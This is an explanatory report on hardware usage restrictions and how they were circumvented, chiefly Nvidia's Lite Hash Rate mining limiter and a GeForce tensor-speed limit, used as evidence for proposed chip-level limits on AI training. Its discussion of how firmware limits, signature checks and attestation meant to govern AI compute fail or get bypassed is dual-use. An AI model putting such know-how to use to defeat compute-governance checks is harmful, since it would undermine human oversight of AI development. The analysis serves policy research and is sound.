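# How hardware usage restrictions have been circumvented, from Nvidia's mining limiter to phones and consoles, and what this predicts for limits on AI training

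## What is a hardware-level usage restriction?

A usage restriction stops or slows a use that a device is physically capable of. For example, many phones run only approved apps, and many game consoles run only licensed games. A more recent example is the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in February 2021. Graphics cards draw the images in computer games, but they are also good at bulk arithmetic, and people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid for large amounts of repetitive calculation. Nvidia wanted the new card to reach gamers, so it announced that its software would recognise the Ethereum calculation and cut the mining speed by about half (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The card's circuits could mine at full speed, but the software limiter, which Nvidia later called Lite Hash Rate, prevented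 it.

Nvidia announced a line of cards for professional miners at the same time that had no sockets for a screen. This is a different kind of limit, because software cannot supply the missing part. A usage restriction leaves the capability in place and relies on something else to block it, so a bypass (any method that fully or partly restores the restricted use) is always conceivable.

Some people now propose similar limits for AI training. Under Plan A, a proposed US-Chinese agreement on AI, enough growth in consumer hardware production could lead to consumer chips being redesigned so that they cannot train AI models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a firmware limit that would block, for example, training spread over more than 16 graphics chips. As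 *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes, such schemes are still mostly policy proposals and not designs that an engineer could build, so the older restrictions on mining, games and phones matter as evidence.

### Where a restriction can sit

A manufacturer can put the restriction in several places, and the choice largely determines who can change it after the device is sold.

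| Place | What it is | Who can change it after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A program that the user starts, such as a video player | The maker, by an update; the owner, by altering or replacing the program |
| Driver | The program through which an operating system controls a component such as a graphics card | The maker, by a new version; the owner chooses which version to install |
| Firmware | Low-level software, stored on the device, that starts and controls its hardware | The maker, by an update; the owner too, unless the device checks for the maker's approval |
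| Boot ROM | The first code a chip runs, fixed at manufacture | Nobody |
| Fused-off silicon | Circuits that the factory has permanently disabled | Nobody; no software can restore them |
| Remote server | A computer that the device must contact for permission | The maker, at any time; the owner can only stay disconnected |

Fusing off part of a chip works well as a lasting limit on quantity, such as the number of active processing units, but it is poorly suited to blocking one use among many. Mining, games and AI training run on much the same arithmetic circuits, so a factory cannot disable those circuits for miners alone. The restriction has to recognise the forbidden use while it is happening, usually through code in the driver or firmware.

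In an essay on proposals to control AI chips, Rohlf (2024) writes that a limit built purely in hardware is harder to defeat than one in firmware, but it costs more per chip, takes up space that could hold more processing units and is difficult to revise. A firmware limit is cheap and flexible, but it is open to the same kinds of programming error as other software. That flexibility can be limited in practice. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards agency NIST, notes that devices may rarely or never receive a firmware update during their lifetime.

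A maker can enforce a restriction in several places at once. Before the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia told PC Gamer that the card's mining limit relied on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). Altering only one of the three is supposed to fail because the other two still check for the original.

### How a signed start-up works

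Drivers and firmware are files that a skilled owner could rewrite if not for the signature check, a cryptographic test that lets a device run only code its maker has approved. The maker uses a secret private key to compute a signature for each piece of code it releases. Each device holds the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them. If anyone alters the code after it is signed, the signature is no longer valid.

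Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the sequence on a phone:

1. When the owner switches the phone on, the main processor runs the boot ROM, which contains Apple's public key.
2. The boot ROM tests the signature on the bootloader, a small program that fetches the operating system, and loads it only if the signature is good.
3. The bootloader applies the same test to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and then runs it.
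4. If a test fails, start-up stops. The owner has to connect the phone to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

Each stage verifies the next, but the boot ROM runs first, so the processor runs it without verification. This is reasonable because the code is permanently set in the silicon, where no attacker can rewrite it. For the same reason, Apple cannot repair a mistake in the boot ROM of any phone it has already sold.

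Graphics chips can work the same way. On Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip for AI, a security controller checks the firmware before it allows the graphics processor to start, according to the product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024). Firmware that has passed such a check can then test whether the maker also approved the driver on the host computer.

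Old firmware complicates this, because its signature stays valid. If version 1 had no limit, or a flawed one, and version 2 fixed this, an owner who could reinstall version 1 would escape the restriction without forging anything. Devices therefore need a way to refuse older firmware, known as rollback protection. Petrie describes the common form, a counter on the chip that can only go up and that records the lowest version the chip will accept. The counter works without an internet connection, but it protects a chip only if somebody has raised it. If the maker ever signs a flawed release, a chip last updated before that release can run it indefinitely.

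Apple uses a server for the same job. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, before installing a system version, a phone sends Apple's server a set of fingerprints of the software, the identification number of its own chip and a random value that guards against reuse. The server signs an approval only if Apple still permits that version, and the approval is valid only for that phone. Apple can stop a flawed version from being installed anywhere by no longer signing it, but owners cannot update without connecting to Apple.

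Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018) write in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* that a passed check establishes who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has modified it since. Both assurances depend on the maker's discipline. A thief may steal the private key, or the maker may sign code it never meant to release.

The check also does not ensure that approved code is free of errors, or even that it enforces the restriction. In March 2021 Nvidia released a driver for developers that removed the mining limit in some configurations. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the driver inadvertently included code meant for internal use. Because the check tests for Nvidia's approval, it could not catch Nvidia's own mistake. The check also takes place when the code loads, so an attacker who finds a bug in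 approved code may be able to take control of it while it runs, without invalidating any signature.

Remote attestation lets someone at a distance check which firmware a chip is running. The chip signs a report of its firmware with its own private key, and the recipient verifies the report with the matching public key. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, includes remote attestation in a design for AI chips that governments could regulate. Attestation only reveals the chip's state, though, and someone else would have to impose any penalty.

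### The owner as adversary

On an ordinary phone, signed start-up mostly serves the owner, who does not want a thief or a piece of malware tampering with the system. A usage restriction points the same machinery at the owner. The person holding the device wants the forbidden use, and may stand to make money from it. (CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get round a mechanism, which can include an otherwise respectable company, and that is the sense here.)

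Security researchers call this the man-at-the-end setting. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker with full control of the machine, who can watch the protected program run, pause it, take it apart and try again. The defender can rely only on protections inside the program itself or on remote servers, not on other services on that machine. Practical protections therefore aim to delay attackers and make the attack not worth carrying out, rather than to stop them completely.

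Basile and colleagues write about software, but a chip with a sound boot ROM is easier to defend than a program on a PC, though how much easier is less clear. CNAS cautions that commercial chip security is not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A state that wants AI chips fits that description, and a large mining business might too. A teenager with a console lacks those resources but may be able to download an exploit that a better-equipped attacker found.

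The owner also has the advantage of time. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the EU cybersecurity agency's guidance for people who test secure chips, compares two cases. If a card holds only its own key, and the operator cancels that key within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card holds a key that the whole system shares, an attack may still be useful even after a year. An owner attacking a usage restriction is usually closer to the second case, since nobody reports the device missing and the restriction has no expiry date.

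A maker that learns of a bypass can issue corrected firmware, but an owner can stay offline and decline to install it. Online games and apps that need current software give people a reason to connect. Owners of a machine that only does calculations have much less reason to. Petrie proposes that AI chips halt unless they periodically receive fresh permission, so an owner who cut off contact would lose the use of the chip.

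### Class breaks and per-device breaks

A class break is a bypass that, once found, works on every device of a model with almost no further effort. A per-device break needs skilled or physical work on each unit. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, uses door locks as an example. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and picking one does not open others of the same design. With a hotel's electronic locks, an attacker may find a flaw that lets them make a card that opens every door, and anyone who obtains the attacker's software can do the same.

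Unlocking many devices takes far less work with a class break than with a per-device break. Suppose a model has sold a million units and an expert needs one month, or 160 working hours, to find a class break. That is a little over half a second per unit. If the bypass is already known but takes one hour of skilled work on each device, unlocking them all takes a million hours, or about 520 years of full-time work for one person. If finding a bypass takes *F* hours and applying it takes *c* hours per device, unlocking *n* devices takes *F* + *cn* hours. A class break has a *c* close to zero, so the average time per device falls close to zero as *n* grows, while the average for a per-device break never falls below *c*.

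The ranking can reverse for small numbers of devices. With these figures, the one-hour method is cheaper for anyone with fewer than 160 devices, and someone with a single card may be willing to pay a repair shop for the hour of work. Having to break the restriction separately on each device hinders mass unlocking far more than it hinders one determined person.

How easily an attack can be repeated on other chips depends a good deal on the design. Rohlf contrasts a programming error present in every chip, which makes the attack easy and general, with a scheme in which the attacker has to extract a different key from each chip using custom equipment. The second scheme can still fail, but the attacker's total effort grows with every chip. ENISA makes the same distinction in its scoring, where a higher total means a harder attack. Work lasting more than a month earns 5 points if it is needed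 to create the attack and 8 if it must be repeated on another device. If the first attack exposes a master key common to all units, the repetition earns no points.

### What counts as a "crack"

Press reports use "circumvented" for at least three different events. In a first demonstration, somebody shows that the restriction can fail on a real device, perhaps in a laboratory and perhaps without publishing the method. A public bypass exists when other people can obtain a working method. Common use begins when a substantial share of owners use that method.

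*FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, notes that creating an attack on software often requires strong expertise, but anyone may be able to repeat it once tools appear on the internet. Whoever holds the tools decides whether to publish them. ENISA tells its testers to assume that attackers share their methods fully, but concedes that this is the worst case, since rival criminal groups may prefer to keep a profitable method to themselves.

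The RTX 3060 caused this kind of confusion within weeks of its launch. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, recounts early stories that miners had beaten the limit. Some of these stories were wrong because the miners were producing Ravencoin, a different currency, and so had not bypassed the Ethereum limit. A real bypass followed in mid-March, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter has been cracked* reported that miners still had major hurdles to overcome, so the bypass was public but not yet in common use.

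How long a restriction lasted depends on which of these events counts as its end. A console maker losing game sales to copying cares mostly about common use of a bypass. If the concern is a single well-funded group, a first demonstration by that group may be enough to defeat the restriction, and outsiders may never learn of it.

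## How did Nvidia's mining limiter work, and how was it bypassed?

Until September 2022, the Ethereum network relied on miners to add each new batch of transactions to its shared record. A miner's computer combined the batch with a trial number and put both through a fixed calculation called a hash, trying new numbers until the result fell below a threshold. The network rewarded the first miner to find a number that worked. Nobody knew a shortcut, so income depended on speed. A card performing *h* hashes a second, on a network performing *H* in total, could expect to earn the fraction *h*/*H* of all rewards, so halving the card's speed would halve its income.

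Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, describes Ethereum hashing as almost entirely a matter of fetching data from scattered places in memory, with its speed limited by memory bandwidth (the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second). Gaming cards have a lot of bandwidth because they redraw a detailed picture dozens of times a second.

*NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) lists an RTX 3060 Ti at 60 million hashes a second using 120 watts, compared with 49 million using 240 watts for the previous generation's RTX 2080 Ti. An RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day at the time, and professional miners were buying cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors.

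### How the limiter recognised mining

Nvidia gave few details of how the limiter worked. In the announcement, Wuebbling mentions only "specific attributes" of the Ethereum algorithm. Smith points out that Ethereum's memory pattern makes it easy to tell apart from games and other kinds of calculation, so the pattern was probably one of those attributes. By May 2021, Smith had not seen the limiter slow anything other than Ethereum mining on an RTX 3060.

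Miners could not evade the limiter by changing the calculation, because the rest of the network would have rejected their results. Commenters on Smith and Cutress's article disagreed about how much this helped Nvidia. Billy Tallis compared the limiter to an antivirus program and expected it to end badly. Another commenter replied that a currency adapts much less easily than a virus, because any change of algorithm splits it into an old currency and a new one.

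The first version of the limiter apparently had to monitor a program for a while before slowing the card. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reports that an RTX 3060 started at about 40 million hashes a second, then slowed until it reached the limit. Notebookcheck reports that the rate fell to 25 million after a few minutes.

The limiter would have achieved little if owners could delete the code that recognized mining. Nvidia first told PC Gamer that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter", then replaced this with the more specific statement about a secure handshake between driver, chip and firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021) explains that Nvidia had encrypted its cards' firmware since the Turing generation, so outsiders could not read, edit and reload it. To remove the limiter, a miner would need either firmware written from scratch or an unrestricted version leaked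 by a company in the supply chain, plus a matching driver. The article also suggested that a programmer might find an easier route, mining without triggering the limiter.

Smith and Cutress were more sceptical and likened the limiter to DRM (digital rights management, technical locks on copying or using films, music and games), which they thought had a poor long-term record. Miners had to defeat only one driver and could then use it on every RTX 3060, which would make the bypass a class break. Tallis thought the lock was the easier half of Nvidia's problem, because the software also had to work out what a program was trying to do. That is much harder than detecting, say, that a processor is running above its rated speed.

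### Nvidia's own driver removes the limit

False reports of a bypass spread in early March 2021. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* found no Chinese miner or pool operator who had seen a real method for getting an RTX 3060 above 40 million hashes a second.

The first real bypass came from Nvidia itself. In the second week of March, it released driver 470.05, which contained internal code by mistake, to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the release mattered so much because every earlier RTX 3060 driver had contained the limit, leaving owners with no unrestricted version to go back to. The new driver gave them a permanent one, with a genuine signature and no expiry date. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but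 many copies were already online, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

The driver left part of the restriction in place. It still checked the width of the card's connection to the motherboard, which probably hampered machines that ran many cards over narrow connections. It also ran on Windows, while most industrial miners preferred Linux. But it effectively removed the limit for someone with one card in a desktop PC. Notebookcheck cites an owner who reported a steady 46 million hashes a second for six hours.

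Nvidia could not restore the limiter on cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep using driver 470.05, so it changed the cards it had yet to make. HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief* reports from Nvidia's release notes that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May 2021 required a newer driver, 466.24, with an updated limiter. A minimum version number would not obviously exclude 470.05, which has a higher number, but TechPowerUp indicates that the reissued card also had a new device ID, the code a driver uses to identify hardware. Driver 470.05 presumably did not recognise the new ID. The reissued card ran at about 21 million hashes a second from the start, without the initial burst.

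On 18 May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Full-speed versions of these models had been launched in late 2020, so Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* promised a "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR) label on the new cards' boxes and in shop listings. The new cards' firmware blocked drivers that predated the limiter. Nvidia did not limit cards already sold or the RTX 3090, which Smith notes gave miners a poorer return at its $1,500 price. By the quarter that ended in January 2022, nearly all desktop GeForce cards of that generation shipped with the limiter, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*.

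### Partial bypasses

The second version worked fully for about three months. On 15 August 2021, an update to the mining program NBMiner raised LHR cards from about 50% of their full Ethereum speed to nearly 70%. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) describes this as working around the limit without fully restoring performance. Tom's Hardware's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* estimates that the update let an RTX 3060 Ti reach up to 41 million hashes a second, compared with about 60 million unrestricted.

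According to KitGuru, another hardware site, NBMiner left the limiter on and deliberately held the card to a fraction of its full speed. This probably worked because the limiter reacted only when mining exceeded some level of activity, and NBMiner stayed below it. If so, the weakness was in how the limiter recognised mining, and an ordinary application could exploit it without changing the driver or firmware.

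Miners soon found a use for the idle 30% as well. Digital Trends reports that they mined a second currency alongside Ethereum. This worked because the limiter ignored most other currencies. Ethereum mining remained below full speed, and the extra income depended on the second currency's price.

Nvidia revised the limiter again for two cards released in early 2022, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* calls this the third version. The label still read only "LHR", so buyers could not tell the version from the label.

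### A fake unlocker and a theft

In February 2022, someone used miners' demand for a full unlock to spread malware. TechSpot's *This GPU hash rate unlocker was just malware* (2022) reports that a user called "Sergey" on the code-sharing site GitHub advertised a tool that would supposedly remove the limiter from any card of the generation by changing its firmware. Tom's Hardware and PC Gamer both ran articles about it. A day later, both had to warn readers that the tool infected their computers, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Utility promising to restore mining performance on Nvidia GPUs actually malware* (2022).

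There had been warning signs. Before the tool's planned release, HotHardware's *That Sketchy NVIDIA RTX LHR Unlocker Tool* pointed out that it needed a special driver available only from its developer. The claim was also technically ambitious, because altered firmware would have had to get past the signature check, which no public bypass had done.

At about the same time, a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and said it had taken about a terabyte of data. Sophos, a security company, reports that this apparently included card schematics, internal documents and the code for drivers and firmware. The group demanded that Nvidia release firmware removing the limiter from every RTX 30 card, and threatened to publish the hardware files if the company refused. Sims's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* reports that the group also claimed to be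 selling its own bypass. Days later it demanded that Nvidia also make its drivers permanently open source, and PortSwigger's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* reports that it set a deadline of that Friday. Nvidia kept the limiter and said, in a statement quoted by Forkast, that it expected no disruption to its business.

Stolen firmware code could show a programmer exactly what the limiter checked for, but the code alone would not let a thief forge Nvidia's signature. It is unclear whether Lapsus$ ever had a working bypass. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* suggests that the group had no chance to publish one before the apparent arrest of its members.

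### NiceHash's full unlock

On 7 May 2022 the mining software company NiceHash announced that its QuickMiner program could restore full Ethereum speed on some LHR cards, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* reports. This time the claim was accurate. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, Liu tested an RTX 3080 Ti, which rose from 77 million hashes a second to between 108 and 110 million. The lower figure probably already included a partial bypass, because TechPowerUp had reported about 58 million for the same model under the limiter. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* gives almost 100 million for the 10-gigabyte RTX 3080, about the same as an unrestricted card.

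The first release ran only on Windows and did not work on the two cards with the third version of the limiter, according to Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. A few RTX 3060 owners also told PC Gamer's sources that they saw no improvement. On 19 May, NiceHash released an update that restored 90% of full speed on the cards with the third version, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

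NiceHash did not publish its method, and Club386 suggests this was to make it harder for Nvidia to respond. The unlock came inside a mining program, and Tom's Hardware expected owners to be able to keep it by staying on their current Nvidia drivers, so it seems to have worked alongside Nvidia's signed software without replacing it. NiceHash may have found a way of mining that the limiter did not recognise, or a bug that let its program interfere with approved code while it ran. Both would leave every signature valid, but this is inference, and NiceHash may have done something else.

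The table separates a bypass's two possible targets: the check that Nvidia had approved the software, and the limiter's ability to recognise mining.

| Date | Method | Ethereum speed | Signature check | Recognition of mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia's 470.05 driver | Full, in some configurations | Passed, because Nvidia had signed the driver | Largely missing from the driver |
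| August 2021 | NBMiner | About 70% | Apparently untouched | Avoided |
| After August 2021 | Mining two currencies at once | About 70%, plus income from the second currency | Apparently untouched | Avoided |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash, most LHR cards | About 100% | Probably untouched (inference) | Avoided or disabled; method unpublished |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash, third version | About 90% | Probably untouched (inference) | Avoided or disabled; method unpublished |

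No public bypass is known to have forged a signature or loaded altered firmware. In its revised statement, Nvidia had promised only that users could not remove the limiter from the driver, and on a narrow reading that may have stayed true. This was of little use to Nvidia, because miners wanted speed and did not care whether the limiter was still installed.

### How long the limiter lasted

Press reports disagreed about how long the NiceHash unlock had taken. Club386 wrote "almost a year" and Cibean wrote "over a year". Harmer (2022), in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*, counted eighteen months from the launch of the RTX 3060, but the actual interval was less than fifteen months. The remaining differences come from the choice of starting date.

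| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 launch, 25 February 2021 | Nvidia's driver error becomes public, by 16 March 2021 | 19 days |
| LHR announcement, 18 May 2021 | NBMiner reaches about 70%, 15 August 2021 | 89 days |
| LHR announcement, 18 May 2021 | NiceHash's full unlock, 7 May 2022 | 354 days |
| RTX 3060 launch, 25 February 2021 | NiceHash's full unlock, 7 May 2022 | 436 days |
| First cards with the third version, early 2022 | NiceHash reaches 90%, 19 May 2022 | Less than five months |

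The second version was therefore bypassed within a year, by a margin of eleven days if the count starts at the announcement. The limiter as a whole took over fourteen months to bypass completely, although the original RTX 3060 had lost most of its protection in under three weeks.

These intervals allow a rough estimate of how much mining the limiter prevented. Suppose a miner bought an LHR card at the start of June 2021, adopted each Ethereum bypass on the day it appeared, and continued until Ethereum mining ended on 15 September 2022. The card would have run for 75 days at 50% of full speed, 265 days at 70% and 131 days at 100%. Its average speed would have been (75 × 0.5 + 265 × 0.7 + 131 × 1) ÷ 471, or about 75% of full speed. The miner would therefore have lost about a quarter of the card's possible hashes, even though the limiter was not fully bypassed for most of the period. The loss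 in money was probably somewhat larger, because mining generally paid better in 2021 than in the summer of 2022.

### What half speed cost a miner

On 16 March 2021 Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at around $5 a day. We can estimate the limiter's effect on this figure by assuming that it cut the card's speed from 50 million hashes a second to 25 million. We also assume that the card uses 119 watts at both speeds, which is TechPowerUp's figure for the reissued model, and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

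1. Running for 24 hours uses about 2.9 kilowatt-hours, which costs 29 cents.
2. At full speed the card must bring in about $5.29 a day to leave $5 of profit.
3. At half speed it brings in about $2.64, which leaves a profit of about $2.35.

The profit falls by slightly more than half because the electricity bill stays the same. At the official price of $329, the unrestricted card would pay for itself in 66 days and the limited one in 140 days, if the Ethereum price and the size of the network did not change.

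That is still a good return, so at these prices the limiter gave miners a reason to prefer other cards but little reason to refuse this one. It did reduce the amount they could afford to bid. A miner who insisted on recovering the cost within 140 days could pay up to $700 for the unrestricted card, but only about $330 for the limited one. In principle, a gamer willing to pay $400 would therefore be able to outbid the miner only for the limited card.

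Estimates of what a card can earn depend on the currency's price, which changes quickly, and on what they include. In February 2021, Broekhuijsen calculated in *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* that the limited card could make up to $7 a day, more than Smith's figure for an unlimited one a few weeks later.

By the time of the full unlock, miners had much less to gain from it. Tom's Hardware estimated that an RTX 3080 Ti earned around $3.50 a day in May 2022, so a new card would take nearly a year to break even. If that figure is for the unlocked speed, raising the mining speed from 70% to 100% added about a dollar a day. Ethereum's developers had already planned to end mining, so few buyers could count on a full year of income. Walton found in *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge* that most cards earned less than 50 cents a day just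 before mining ended.

### Did more cards reach gamers?

The best-known estimate of miners' share of the market comes from Jon Peddie Research, a consulting firm that tracks graphics card shipments. Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021) reports the firm's estimate that miners and speculators bought 25% of the cards shipped that quarter, about 700,000 cards worth about $500 million. PC Gamer's *Cryptominers grabbed 25% of all GPUs at the start of 2021* notes that the figure covers only professional operations and rests on some large assumptions. It is also too early to measure the limiter's effect, since the RTX 3060 was on sale for only the last five weeks of the quarter and the other LHR cards did not yet exist. Nvidia said in early 2022 that it had "limited visibility" into how far mining affected demand for its chips.

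Interviews with miners suggest the limiter was a weak deterrent. Notebookcheck's *Crypto miners reveal Nvidia's LHR solution to get GeForce RTX 30 series*, summarising a PCMag investigation from January 2022, quotes one miner who called the limiter pointless and another who was running about 20 LHR cards. The second had bought them partly because shortages left few alternatives and partly because software had already restored 70% to 75% of the speed. NiceHash said the limiter had not discouraged miners at all, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The investigation also quoted people who were still mining, so anyone the limiter had put off was less likely to appear in it.

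Prices are a more neutral test, because miners who cared about the limiter should have paid extra for unrestricted cards. Some evidence suggests that they did. TechSpot (2021) found that eBay prices for the RTX 3060 Ti fell by an average of 6% in August 2021, which it attributed to the arrival of LHR models, while the RTX 3070 became more expensive. In September, crazyjohnny (2021), a user of the card maker EVGA's forum, observed in *LHR and Scalper Pricing* that LHR cards sold closer to their official prices than unrestricted ones did. By early 2022 the premium was small. Another forum user, legcramp, found unrestricted RTX 3060 Ti cards at about $900 and LHR versions at $800, with no difference for the RTX 3080. Forum posts are weak evidence, but miners would have paid far more than an eighth extra if the limiter still halved their income.

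Prices of both kinds of card also followed the wider market. A mid-2021 entry in Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) describes a very strong correlation between card prices and potential Ethereum profits. Smith and Cutress had predicted this before the limiter's release, reasoning that miners would value the hardware more than gamers did as long as mining paid well, and that a restriction could only shift the balance slightly.

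Each card earned a fraction *h*/*H* of Ethereum's mining rewards, where *h* was the card's hash rate and *H* was the network's total. Even a perfect limiter that halved the speed of all hardware on the network would have halved both *h* and *H*, so every miner would have earned as much as before. Nvidia's limiter reduced the income of LHR cards only because they competed with older Nvidia cards and rival hardware that it did not affect.

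Nvidia hoped that miners would turn to its separate Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP) cards, which had limits of their own. Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call* reported CMP revenue of $155 million for the first quarter, which ended in early May 2021, and forecast $400 million for the second. The CFO commentary gives $105 million for the third quarter, $24 million for the fourth and $550 million for the year. That leaves about $266 million for the second quarter, a third less than the forecast. Gaming revenue for the year was $12.5 billion.

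HotHardware took the low fourth-quarter figure as a sign that the limiter was not deterring miners from gaming cards. That may be right, but the mining cards were also unattractive. The fastest, the 90HX, performed 86 million hashes a second at 320 watts, or 0.27 million per watt. An RTX 3080 Ti with the limiter working achieved 0.29 million per watt, by TechPowerUp's figures. A miner could also later sell the gaming card to a gamer, whereas the mining card had no display output and would be worth little once mining stopped.

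### Nvidia's interest in the limiter

That difference in resale value also helps explain why Nvidia wanted a limiter. Nvidia presented it as a way to get cards to gamers, but the company stood to gain in other ways. When a previous mining boom ended in 2018, miners sold their used cards to gamers, and the resulting glut hurt Nvidia's sales of new ones. Smith notes that mining cards would not return to the gaming market like this and that Nvidia could charge more for them. Smith and Cutress add that Nvidia had long been good at selling different products to different groups of customers.

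Nvidia also faced pressure from investors. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA's Crypto Calamity* (2022) discusses the US securities regulator's case over Nvidia's disclosure of how much an earlier mining boom had contributed to its revenue. The limiter was one of Nvidia's assurances to investors and customers about how it would handle miners.

No law required Nvidia to restrict mining, and no regulator set a standard for the limiter. Nvidia decided which cards to include, and it could accept an imperfect restriction if repairs cost more than they were worth. It had little reason to keep miners out completely, since it earned money from every card they bought. Some manufacturers may have been even less committed. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #LHR* describes an unrestricted MSI card that surfaced after the limiter had become standard. TechPowerUp thought MSI might have been selling such cards directly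 to miners, but this remains unconfirmed.

When NiceHash released its unlock in May 2022, Tom's Hardware doubted that a response from Nvidia would be worth the effort. An approaching change to Ethereum, known as the Merge, would soon make the limiter unnecessary. On 15 September 2022 the network replaced mining with proof of stake, in which participants deposit currency to help validate transactions. Hashing no longer earned anything on Ethereum, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that no other currency paid miners well enough to replace Ethereum.

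About a month later Nvidia dropped the limiter in driver 522.25 without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer confirmed the removal by testing an RTX 3080 Ti on Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency that still used a nearly identical algorithm. The card's speed rose from 75 million hashes a second on an older driver to over 103 million on the new one. TechPowerUp suspected Nvidia wanted to clear unsold stock by making it attractive to miners again. PC Gamer thought this made little sense, because the card was nowhere near profitable even at the higher speed.

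## What happened to other limits on graphics cards?

Nvidia's mining limiter, Lite Hash Rate, had to detect that a program was mining before it could slow it down. Nvidia has also sold cards with simpler limits, which slow one type of arithmetic, hide part of the memory or reduce a connection's bandwidth. These limits apply to every program, so disguising a program does not help. Several of them also affect resources that AI needs, which makes them closer precedents for a restriction on AI training than Lite Hash Rate.

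### Half-speed tensor arithmetic on GeForce cards

Most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which it accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. Each number in the resulting matrix is a sum of many products, and Nvidia's recent cards calculate these sums in dedicated circuits called tensor cores. Programs often store the numbers to be multiplied in 16 bits to save time and memory, but keep the running total in 32 bits so that rounding errors don't build up.

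On the GeForce RTX 20, 30 and 40 series, the tensor cores ran at half speed when they accumulated results in 32-bit precision. TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* locates the limit in the tensor cores themselves. Nvidia disclosed the lower speed in its published specifications. Its more expensive professional cards from the RTX 20 and 30 generations did not have the limit, which gave AI developers a reason to buy them.

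In October 2026, hobbyists removed the limit with a firmware exploit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*. The exploit doubled the peak tensor speed of an RTX 4090 and made matrix multiplication on an RTX 3090 Ti up to 80% faster. The RTX 20 series went on sale in 2018 and the RTX 40 series in 2022, so the limit had lasted about eight years on the oldest cards and four on the newest. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia signs its firmware, so the hobbyists presumably exploited a flaw in code that Nvidia had signed.

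Most programs sped up by less than the peak figures. If a program spends 60% of its time on the slowed arithmetic, doubling the speed of that arithmetic cuts its total running time by 30%, which makes it about 43% faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the unlock did not make chatbots write answers faster, because that speed depends on memory bandwidth, but that it can speed up image generation and the reading of long prompts. Training, like reading a long prompt, processes many words at once, so it probably benefits more than chatting does.

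A low speed on a specification sheet can reflect the chip's design rather than a restriction of this kind. TechPowerUp lists one of Nvidia's mining cards at 1/64 of its normal speed for double precision, which uses 64-bit numbers. If a chip has few double-precision circuits, no firmware change can make up for the shortage. Restricting double precision would do little to stop AI training, which mostly uses shorter numbers.

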